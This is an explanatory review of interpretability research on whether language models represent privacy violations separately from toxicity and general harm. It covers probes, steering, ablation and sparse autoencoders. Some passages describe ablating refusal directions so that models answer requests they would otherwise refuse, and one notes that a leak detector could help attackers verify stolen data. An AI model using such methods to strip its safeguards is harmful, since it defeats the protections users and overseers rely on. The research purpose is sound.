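# Do Language Models Represent Privacy Separately from Toxicity and Harm?

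## Privacy, toxicity and harm, and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle a lot of personal information and sometimes disclose it when they should not. Researchers have begun to look inside these models for a signal that marks such disclosures, and to ask whether it differs from the signals that mark abusive language or dangerous requests. For example, a doctor might discuss a patient's depression with a specialist, then tell the same story just as politely at a dinner party. Only the second disclosure violates the patient's privacy.

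### Five notions that go under the name of privacy

The narrowest notion of privacy covers personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that can identify a person, such as a name, an email address or an ID number. NIST, the US standards institute, also records a broader definition that covers anything "linked or linkable" to an individual, including medical and financial records. The narrow sense is easier to test because email addresses and social security numbers have recognisable forms.

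Information is sensitive because of its topic, such as health, sexuality, money or religion. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) note in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that privacy rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada and China all restrict data processing according to the data's category. Sensitive information doesn't always identify a person, as in "someone at this table has depression", and identifying information, such as a plumber's advertised phone number, isn't always sensitive.

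An inappropriate disclosure happens when someone passes information to a recipient who, by the norms of the situation, should not have it. The topic alone does not determine whether this has happened. The doctor's talk with the specialist probably contained both a name and a diagnosis, and nothing was wrong with it. A disclosure can also be inappropriate when the information seems harmless. In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) discuss doxing, the publication of personal data so that others can find and harass someone. The data is often a home address, and they complain that courts tend to see no harm in publishing it because an address looks innocuous in the abstract. A detector for sensitive topics would miss the harm for the same reason.

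Confidentiality is the duty of someone who already holds information to keep it secret. The duty usually comes from a promise or a professional role. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a chart by the Enterprivacy Consulting Group, gives the example of a doctor who breaches this duty by revealing patient information to friends on social media. The doctor at the dinner party breaches it too. A guest who repeats the story the next day has promised nothing, though repeating it may still be inappropriate. Confidential information also does not have to be about a person. For example, a company may tell its chatbot to keep the company's own instructions secret.

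Damage to reputation is a consequence. Citron and Solove describe it as injury to a person's standing in the community, which can make them lose business, a job or social acceptance. Defamation law deals with false statements, and the Enterprivacy chart separates disclosure, which reveals something true, from distortion, which spreads something false or misleading. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a real person damages that person's reputation without revealing anything. If the dinner guests are kind, the patient's reputation may not suffer, but the patient still has grounds to complain.

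### Toxicity and harm

Toxicity means abusive, hateful or insulting language. It depends largely on the wording, so a classifier can often detect it without knowing who is speaking to whom. General harm is a broader, looser category that covers requests developers want a model to decline, such as help with weapons, malware or fraud. A general harm signal is a probe or direction inside the model that separates these requests from ordinary ones.

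Confusingly, "harm" has a second sense. Lawyers such as Citron and Solove use it to mean an injury to somebody, whether physical, economic or reputational. The doctor's gossip may well be harmful in this sense, even if it doesn't resemble anything an AI developer would classify as harmful content.

The distinction matters in practice because companies commonly screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, a second model that checks text against a list of harm categories. If the list includes privacy, it is usually one category among many. Research often groups privacy with other harms too. In *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues score privacy by taking the privacy questions from SALAD-Bench, a general safety test, and having an automated judge give the answers a "safety rate". This score doesn't show whether the model or the judge distinguishes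 privacy from other harms. If a model represents privacy violations as one more kind of harm, a good harm detector might catch both. If it doesn't, the detector will miss leaks that are politely worded, and a developer who makes the model more cautious in general may end up with one that still leaks private information or that refuses to share it when it should, such as when briefing a specialist.

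### Contextual integrity

To study privacy in language models, researchers need a rule for deciding which disclosures are violations. Many take this rule from contextual integrity, a theory the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists several tests for language models based on this theory, including ConfAIde.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a later restatement of the theory, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. The theory gives secrecy no special standing. A doctor who briefs a specialist does not trade the patient's privacy for better treatment, because that flow was appropriate to begin with. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. A full description of a norm or flow specifies five parameters: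 the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). The most familiar transmission principle is "with consent", and others include "in confidence", "with a warrant" and "reciprocally". The doctor's two conversations compare as follows.

| Parameter | With the specialist | At the dinner party |
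|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The treating doctor | The same person, as a guest |
| Recipient | A specialist involved in the care | Other guests |
| Information type | A diagnosis of depression | A diagnosis of depression |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Casual talk, without consent |

In an introduction for engineers, Malkin (2023) describes a doctor who is also a friend or relative. What she hears as a physician falls under different norms from what she hears at a family function. The theory counts actors by the role they are playing, so the sender changes even though the doctor is one person. The patient and the diagnosis, which a keyword filter could spot, stay the same.

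Nissenbaum requires values for all five parameters, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applies this to AI, arguing that a change in any one parameter can change what people expect, and that the text of a conversation often does not contain enough information to determine those expectations. If a model has no information about who will read its answer, it has no basis for a correct judgment, and researchers will not find one in its activations.

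Norms can also be bad, so the theory includes a way to judge them, based first on the interests of the people affected, then on broader ethical and political values, and lastly on the purposes of the context. Patients who fear gossip may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare and endangers other people too. But the same reasoning can count against the patient's privacy, as when a doctor must report an infectious disease to public health officials.

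The five parameters leave out how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded" to add this. Norms may also conflict, and a new technology may not have any yet. Researchers sometimes simplify the theory by using fewer parameters. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) concentrate on information type, recipient and transmission principle, reasoning that the subject and sender identify the actors but don't directly decide whether the flow is acceptable. Nissenbaum allows such omissions in closed settings where the missing values are obvious, though in the doctor's case the sender's role seems to affect whether the flow is acceptable. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that research on language models often borrows the theory's vocabulary while departing from its basic tenets, and that this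 can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Solove's taxonomy

The legal scholar Daniel Solove starts from the problems instead of from a definition. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, restates a taxonomy that he first published twenty years earlier, with sixteen kinds of problem in four groups:

- **Information collection:** surveillance and interrogation.
- **Information processing:** aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion.
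- **Information dissemination:** breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion.
- **Invasion:** intrusion and decisional interference.

Solove holds that these problems resemble one another the way family members do, without any one feature common to all of them. He takes this idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His critics María Angel and Ryan Calo object that a concept defined this loosely cannot be used to decide what counts as a privacy problem. Solove replies that narrow definitions do more harm, because courts then overlook injuries that fall outside them.

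If Solove is right about the concept of privacy, there is little reason to expect a model to have a single internal signal for all of it, and a search for one may return an average of several things. The types on his list also differ in how closely they resemble general harm. A harm detector might well catch blackmail, which is a crime, but a court putting its unredacted records online, an example of increased accessibility, looks like routine administration. Zhang and colleagues build their training examples from all sixteen types, so any signal they extract may reflect both privacy and general harm.

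### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in current models, and passes that vector through a series of layers. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state, written *h* below. The model computes the next token from the final layer's activation at the last token, so anything it has computed about the text, including perhaps who is asking and whether they should know, has to pass through activations to affect the output.

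Most of the methods below assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space of vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. They pair it with the superposition hypothesis, under which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, one concept can slightly disturb the reading of another, which is called interference.

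### Reading a property: probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. Researchers collect texts with known labels, say appropriate and inappropriate disclosures, run them through the model and save *h* at a chosen layer, often at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression:

P(inappropriate | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

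The vector *w* has one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels. Since *w* is a direction, the probe in effect measures how far an activation lies along it.

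Researchers judge a probe by its score on examples it has not seen. Wang and colleagues split their data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. They do this separately for every layer. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

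A high score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something else. If every inappropriate example takes place at a party and every appropriate one in a clinic, a probe that detects parties will also score well. The main remedy is to use pairs of texts that differ in the relevant parameter and as little else as possible.

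The difference-of-means direction is cruder and needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations of one group of texts and subtract the average of the other:

v = mean(h for group A) − mean(h for group B)

Logistic regression will use any combination of numbers that helps to separate the groups, while this method uses only the groups' centres. The meaning of *v* depends on which texts are compared. Zhang and colleagues compare privacy violations, such as a hospital employee leaking a patient's condition on social media, with texts that involve privacy but violate nothing, such as parents using a baby monitor. If the second group had been unrelated text, much of the difference would probably have been in topic. To compare two directions, researchers often compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A low value is necessary, but not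 sufficient, to call two representations distinct.

### Changing a property: steering and ablation

Reading a signal cannot establish what it does. For that researchers intervene while the model runs. In steering they add a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average violation from the average non-violation, so adding their *v* should move the model away from violations. They apply it at every step of text generation but in only one layer at a time, to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

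Ablation removes a direction instead. With *u* as the direction scaled to length 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The product *h · u* measures how much of the activation lies along *u*, and the formula subtracts that amount. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and *u* is (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4), so later computation can't use the original first number.

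Steering and ablation test different things. If steering along a direction changes what a model discloses, that direction can influence disclosure, though the model may not normally rely on it. If ablating the direction changes the behaviour, the model was relying on something along it, which might be privacy or another concept that partly shares the direction. Both methods can mislead when the intervention is too strong, because a model that produces only incoherent text won't disclose private information either. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues report the leakage rate, which is the share of cases in which the model discloses what it should have withheld, alongside a second score that also counts incoherent answers and needless refusals as failures.

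### Taking an activation apart: sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builder went looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For an activation *x*, its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* and *bᵢ* are learned values for feature *i*, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, gives every feature a direction *dᵢ* and rebuilds the activation by adding those directions up in proportion to their activity, plus a constant *c*:

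x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises two losses at once:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity loss, which penalizes every active feature and so pushes most of them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that if λ is too low, many features fire together and none is easy to interpret, while if it is too high, the rebuilt activation loses information, which may include a faint signal. The learned set of features can be very large. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot. To ablate a feature, researchers set its activity to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation.

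Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and summarising what they have in common, as Shu and colleagues explain. The label is therefore a guess from the strongest cases. A feature labelled "email addresses" might respond only to the @ sign. Templeton and colleagues test whether the concept is present when a feature fires, and whether changing the feature changes the output as expected. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires whenever its concept appears, and a privacy monitor would depend on that reliability. They also warn against reading much into a feature's existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a feature that responds to talk about data protection may have nothing to do with whether a model discloses a friend's diagnosis.

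## What would show that privacy is represented separately from harm

Researchers who report that a language model "represents privacy" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a probe can separate privacy violations from acceptable disclosures using the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model has a general concept of privacy, so that the same signal marks a leaked diagnosis, salary or home address. The strongest is that this signal also affects what the model discloses.

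A high probe score supports only the claim that information about privacy can be read from the model. Determining whether that signal differs from the model's signal for harm requires further tests.

### Readable does not mean general

A harm probe's high score can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but it often fell sharply on other datasets. For example, one probe on Gemma-3-27b-it scored 99.4% on the dataset it had trained on and 0% on HarmBench, another dataset of harmful requests, all of which it labelled harmless.

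To find out what the probes had learned, researchers replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When a chatbot paraphrased the rewrites so that the phrasing changed too, the probes classified most of them correctly. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to a model's internals, did nearly as well as the probes on the original task.

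Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that punctuation alone separated harmful requests from ordinary ones in one popular pair of datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, because the harmful requests all end with a full stop and the ordinary ones almost never do. After he stripped the punctuation, a direction fitted on this pair still separated unfamiliar harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, averaged over 12 small models, so harm probes don't always fail on new data. The probe whose performance collapsed on HarmBench was trained on harmful questions and ordinary instructions, and it may simply have learned to tell questions from instructions.

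Privacy probes run the same risk. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may instead be detecting which word is present. A privacy probe could likewise respond to words like "diagnosis" or "secret", or to the template the examples share.

A probe that tracks privacy violations may still track only one kind. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained probes to detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent in two settings, insurance and scheduling. The directions learned in the two settings were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0 across the layers of Qwen 2.5 32B. Privacy was readable in both settings, but it does not appear to be represented as one general concept.

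### The usual safeguards

One safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give each word a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A high score on these labels shows that the probe can memorise. On real parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so the network's score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what the model represents. A privacy version could assign "private" and "not private" to topics at random and check how well a probe learns those labels.

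A weakness of control tasks is that they assume only the probe can be responsible for learning the random labels, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Activations contain a lot of information about which word is present, and the word determines the label.

Another safeguard is to hold out whole topics, such as training on health and money and testing on religion and sexuality. A random split is too easy a test when researchers generate many examples from a few sentences. In their single-turn insurance data, Das and Fioretto combine 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles to get 16,000 examples. They never put the same combination in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt can appear in both with different profiles. Their near-perfect accuracy may therefore be partly due to familiar prompts.

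Random directions can test whether the effect of steering or ablation depends on the chosen direction or would come from disturbing the model in any direction. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered a speech model towards different emotions, then repeated the experiment with four random vectors of the same length. A classifier gave unsteered speech a 0.60 probability of sounding neutral. The random vectors kept this between 0.53 and 0.60, while the emotion vectors lowered it to 0.13 or less.

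### Readable does not mean used

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) contains a small counterexample that adapts easily to privacy. Suppose a model chooses whichever of two actions scores higher. "Disclose" always scores 0, while "Withhold" scores −1 when disclosure would be inappropriate and −2 when it would be fine. A probe could distinguish the two cases perfectly, but the model would disclose in both.

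Real models may do something similar. Wang and colleagues, studying contextual integrity, report that probes identified whether a disclosure was appropriate with near-perfect accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the probe's examples asked the model to judge a disclosure, whereas the role-plays asked it to respond in character. Perhaps the model works out whether a disclosure is appropriate mainly when someone asks it to.

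Ablation can test whether a model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used ablation and found that a high probe score did not mean the model was using the information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes four steps: check that the information is present, remove it and see whether performance drops, compare the result with that of removing the same amount of random information, and put the information back to see whether performance recovers. A privacy test would use the leakage rate as the performance measure.

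### Cross-detection

Researchers can compare a privacy signal with a harm signal in four ways: cross-detection, alignment, removal and double dissociation. In cross-detection, they run a harm probe on privacy violations and acceptable disclosures, and a privacy probe on harmful and harmless requests. If both score near chance, neither probe's signal works for the other's task.

Both directions matter, because a harm probe might detect privacy violations while a privacy probe still misses a request for malware.

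A harm probe may score low on privacy requests because it can't recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, whatever the model represents. Das and Fioretto's harm probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on privacy requests, but this result is hard to interpret unless the probe first passes a test on new kinds of harm. A high score would also be ambiguous, because the harm and privacy examples might share phrasing.

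### Alignment and the baseline problem

The second comparison is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Like the directions themselves, it depends on the comparison texts. Researchers often use ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, as the baseline for both. Leaking a secret and insulting someone are both unusual compared with asking for a recipe, so both directions will include whatever the model uses to represent unusual requests.

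Suppose activations have only three axes: how unusual the request is, how private it is and how toxic it is. Subtracting neutral text gives:

privacy − neutral = (3, 1, 0)

toxicity − neutral = (3, 0, 1)

cosine = (3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√10 × √10) = 9/10 = 0.9

It looks as if the model barely distinguishes privacy from toxicity. Now suppose the researchers use matched comparison texts. They compare leaks with acceptable disclosures of equally sensitive facts, and insults with angry complaints that aren't abusive. Most of the unusualness cancels:

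privacy − matched text = (0.5, 1, 0)

toxicity − matched text = (0.5, 0, 1)

cosine = 0.25 / (√1.25 × √1.25) = 0.2

The model is the same in both cases. Only the comparison texts have changed.

Subtracting the same neutral baseline from the private and toxic averages can raise the cosine between them, even when the original averages are perpendicular. Let A, B and N be the average activations of private, toxic and neutral texts, measured from a common centre, and suppose they are mutually perpendicular and each has length 1. Then (A − N) · (B − N) = N · N = 1. Each difference has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2.

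This may affect published results. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, and found that the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. For ten of the 11 directions, they subtracted the same pool of harmless prompts. The arithmetic above gives values around 0.5 for unrelated groups, so these cosines are weak evidence that the refusals have anything in common.

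Matching the texts in the first place is safer than subtracting the shared part afterwards, because subtraction can itself make directions look opposed. When Kuli removed the main component shared by his emotion directions, the cosine between "angry" and "happy" went from 0.69 to −0.56. With two directions of equal length, removing their average direction always leaves exact opposites, with a cosine of −1.

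A cosine also has to be compared with what chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for an activation, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.25 between the privacy and harm directions would therefore be far above chance, but the directions would still be far from identical, at about 76 degrees apart.

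The highest cosine we can expect may be lower than 1, because each direction is an estimate. Kuli computed each emotion's direction twice, using different speakers. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of only 0.65 with each other, and "angry" had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise". The 0.60 is therefore almost as high as the data allows, though on its own it might suggest that the two emotions are fairly distinct.

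The angle between two directions also depends on how researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer found two harm directions in the same layer that were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3. One came from the last token and the other from the highest values across all the tokens, and each still detected harm well on activations read the other way. Since two directions for the same concept can be this far apart, a cosine of 0.3 between privacy and harm doesn't show that the model represents them separately. A low cosine also doesn't show that two directions have different effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that steering vectors built by different methods were nearly perpendicular but had comparable effects on behaviour.

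### Removal

In a removal test, researchers project the harm direction out of the activations and train a new privacy probe on what is left. They then project out the privacy direction and train a new harm probe. If both probes still work, the activations contain information about privacy that isn't just information about harm, and vice versa, but the test doesn't show that the model uses either kind of information.

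After removing harm information from a model's activations, it makes sense to check that a new harm probe fails before drawing any conclusion about privacy. Llorente-Saguer removed a harm direction and fitted a new one to the remaining activations of four models. The average AUROC fell to 0.60, close to guessing, when he pooled activations across tokens, but only to 0.78 when he read them at the last token. A privacy probe trained on those last-token activations could still be relying on leftover harm information. Removing a single direction may also not be enough, since *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes harm as a subspace built from several subcategories.

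The baseline problem arises here too. In the example above, removing the toxicity direction (3, 0, 1) from the privacy direction (3, 1, 0) leaves (0.3, 1, −0.9). This removes most of the unusualness but introduces a large negative toxic component. A probe that used the new direction would give polite texts higher privacy scores than rude ones, even if both leaked the same fact.

### Double dissociation

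The most demanding test is behavioural. Researchers ablate the privacy direction and check that the model leaks more private information but does not help with malware more often. They then ablate the harm direction and check that the model helps with malware more often but does not leak more private information. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

Showing that an ablation affects one behavior much more than another isn't enough without the reverse test. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction for safety refusals, and those refusals largely disappeared. The models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that had other problems, such as being incomplete or beyond the models' abilities. This suggests that a second mechanism produced the remaining refusals, but they might simply have been harder to remove. If ablating a direction for incomplete requests left safety refusals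 intact, that explanation would be much less likely. In a privacy experiment, leakage might also fail to rise after an ablation because it was already high.

A failed double dissociation doesn't prove that privacy and harm are a single concept, because separate signals for each could both feed into a common tendency to refuse. When Joad and colleagues steered along their various refusal directions, each had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. It would help to measure something other than refusal, such as whether the model answers a question but leaves out the private detail.

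### The four-cell design

Many of these problems arise because private examples differ from toxic ones in too many ways. A cleaner experiment varies privacy and toxicity independently. In each example in the table, a doctor talks about a patient, and the only changes are who is listening and whether the doctor includes an insult.

| | Polite | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a violation** (to the specialist treating her) | "Maria Lopez has depression. She has missed two appointments." | "Maria Lopez has depression. The stupid cow has missed two appointments." |
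| **Privacy violation** (to guests at a dinner party) | "Maria Lopez has depression. She has missed two appointments." | "Maria Lopez has depression. The stupid cow has missed two appointments." |

The same design works for harmful requests. A user might ask a chatbot to write a message telling colleagues about Friday's lunch (neither private nor harmful), telling them about Maria's depression (private), selling them a fake investment (harmful), or threatening to tell them about Maria's depression unless she pays (both).

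Let *m* with two labels stand for the average activation in a cell. The two directions are then:

privacy = ½ [(m private, toxic − m public, toxic) + (m private, polite − m public, polite)]

toxicity = ½ [(m private, toxic − m private, polite) + (m public, toxic − m public, polite)]

"Public" is shorthand for "not a violation". Each direction comes from comparing texts that are equally balanced on the other property, which also removes the artefact caused by the shared baseline. If the four averages are unrelated and of equal length, the cosine between the two directions is 0 instead of 0.5. Texts in the polite, acceptable cell still have to be about as unusual as those in the other three, or some of the artefact remains.

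Researchers can also use this design to test generality more directly, by training a privacy probe only on polite texts and testing it on toxic ones. If the probe fails, the model may represent privacy leaks differently in toxic and polite texts, or the probe may have relied on politeness.

A probe may still use the listener as a shortcut and simply detect parties. The full set of texts should therefore include acceptable disclosures at parties, such as a guest talking about her own depression, and violations in clinics, such as a receptionist reading out a diagnosis in the waiting room.

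Researchers have used similar designs for other questions. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) varies two grammatical properties independently while keeping the surrounding text fixed. Joad and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model should refuse and whether it does. Sorting prompts this way would also help in studying privacy. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a "harm" direction may partly be a refusal direction unless the data includes harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused.

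### Why perpendicular directions may not act independently

If the privacy and harm directions have a cosine of 0 at one layer, removing one doesn't change the amount along the other at that layer. But later layers compute new values from the whole activation, and their output along one direction can depend on their input along the other. So even an accurately measured cosine of 0 doesn't guarantee that researchers can change one signal without changing the other.

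Suppose an activation is (3, 4), where the first number tracks harm and the second tracks privacy. The next layer adds the first number to the second, which gives (3, 7). If researchers ablate harm before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 4), and the layer leaves it unchanged. The final privacy value is then 4 instead of 7, even though the two axes are perpendicular and the ablation changed only the harm value.

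Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this in real models. They took a standard refusal direction, searched for a second one perpendicular to it, and ran 128 harmful requests through the model. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore define a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions *u* and *v* meet it if, at every layer examined:

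cos(h, u) = cos(h with v ablated, u)

cos(h, v) = cos(h with u ablated, v)

Here *h* is the activation at that layer, and "with v ablated" means the researchers have removed *v* throughout the model, so the equation includes the effects of removing it from earlier layers. The equation holds only if removing one direction does not change how strongly the other appears.

Wollschläger and colleagues found approximate examples of such directions by penalising any change in these cosines during the search. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard refusal direction and a new one barely affected each other, but ablating the new one made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Ablating several independent directions together worked better than ablating one, which suggests that they control partly different mechanisms.

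Researchers could make the same measurement with a privacy direction and a harm direction. If ablating the harm direction weakens the privacy signal in later layers, a developer who edits one may accidentally change the other, even if the cosine between the two directions is 0.

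## Names, addresses and other identifying data

A model can recognise identifying data such as an address in text, recall such data from its training set, and judge whether to give it to the person asking. Researchers may describe work on any of these abilities as preventing leaks of personally identifiable information (PII), though a system can be good at one and bad at another.

Suppose 12 Mill Lane is the office of an accountant who advertises it on her website, and 14 Mill Lane is the home of a woman who moved there to escape a stalker. A stranger asks a chatbot for both addresses.

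| | The accountant's office | The stalking victim's home |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an address? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a model have memorised it? | Yes | Yes |
| Should a chatbot tell a stranger? | Yes | No |

The two addresses have the same form, and each identifies a particular person. Under contextual integrity, only the second disclosure is a violation. A probe or feature that doesn't distinguish between the two may still be useful, but it doesn't measure privacy as contextual integrity defines it.

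### Recognising identifying data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector in commercial use, which gives an idea of how well recognition can work. Goodfire built it for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group that wanted to filter PII out of the messages customers send to its AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that works alongside the one answering customers, and classified each token as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

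Goodfire compared three kinds of probe. The plain probe reads the activation at one token, while the attention probe also learns which other tokens to take into account. The SAE probe first converts the activation into 32,768 features, then classifies those. The plain and SAE probes were nonlinear classifiers built from large sets of decision trees, which worked better than logistic regression.

To avoid training on customers' real data, Goodfire trained its probes on messages written by a language model, then tested them on real messages from Rakuten. The SAE probes found more of the PII than the plain or attention probes did. This surprised Goodfire, since most earlier comparisons had found no advantage in SAE features. Goodfire suggests that the difference may come from the large gap between the artificial and real messages, or from the amount of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B does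 not officially support. In a separate test on artificial messages in English only, the SAE probe did not beat the plain one.

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that really are PII with the share of PII that the detector flags. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the PII. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run as the probe, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

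The gap between 96% and 51% is easy to overinterpret, because the probe had learned from labelled examples, whereas the prompted model was used without fine-tuning. Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the same job. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding at least half of an item counted as a success. Recognising personal data well therefore doesn't require access to the internals of a large model.

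Goodfire's detector should label both Mill Lane addresses as "address". That suits Rakuten because it is much more concerned about missing PII than about removing too much. But the labels don't record who may know an address, so a probe could score 100% on this task without picking up anything about privacy.

### Recalling a genuine detail

Chatbots often invent personal details, and an invented address does not reveal where anyone lives. In *PrivacyXray*, He, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a detector to tell genuine details from invented ones. They created 5,000 fictional people with 16 types of personal data each, including home addresses, bank account numbers and diagnoses. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on part of this data, asked the models about these people, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. They then trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal states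 whether its answer was correct.

The classifier uses a model's candidate answers from before the last layer. Researchers can read these by applying the model's final step, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token, to the activations of earlier layers. When a model answered correctly, it tended to settle on a token early. In one example, the model had to recall an email address, and "christ" was the leading candidate in each of the last five layers. When the model got a phone number wrong, the leading candidate kept changing, even though the model's final confidence was 90%. He and colleagues measure this stability by comparing candidates between layers and within each layer, and they add two measures of the model's confidence.

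The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.7% across the five models, ranging from 90.9% to 95.5%. Accuracy fell to 79.5% on numerical types of data missing from its training set, such as phone numbers, and to 68.4% on missing verbal types, such as diagnoses. He and colleagues also collected 100 real personal details from public sources and tested two models that they had not fine-tuned on private data. Accuracy averaged about 69% on both.

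These results seem to measure recall in general. When He and colleagues mixed Enron email addresses with ordinary facts, the classifier was still right 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. A method designed to catch made-up facts of any kind also scored 88% on the private data. If a model had memorised both addresses on Mill Lane, the classifier would probably mark both as genuine, as it would a correct answer about the capital of France. The classifier could still help a company find out whether a suspected leak was real. He and colleagues point out that it could also help an attacker check stolen information.

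### The search for privacy neurons

Other researchers have tried to stop models from producing memorised details by switching off parts of the model. Early on, they looked for "privacy neurons". A neuron is a single unit in a layer's calculations that outputs one number.

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on the Enron emails. The collection contains over 500,000 messages that a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company Enron. To score a neuron, they raised its value in steps from zero to its normal level and added up the effect of each step on the probability of a private phrase. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. This pushed memorised phone numbers about 60 times further down the model's ranking of possible numbers but hardly affected memorised names. The phone numbers were still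 far easier to guess than in a model that had never seen the emails.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that privacy depends on context, but "for the convenience of research" they mostly test a narrow definition that covers names and phone numbers. When they applied their method to 100 randomly chosen sentences, the model became worse at reproducing those too. The neurons the method identifies may therefore have more to do with memorisation than with privacy.

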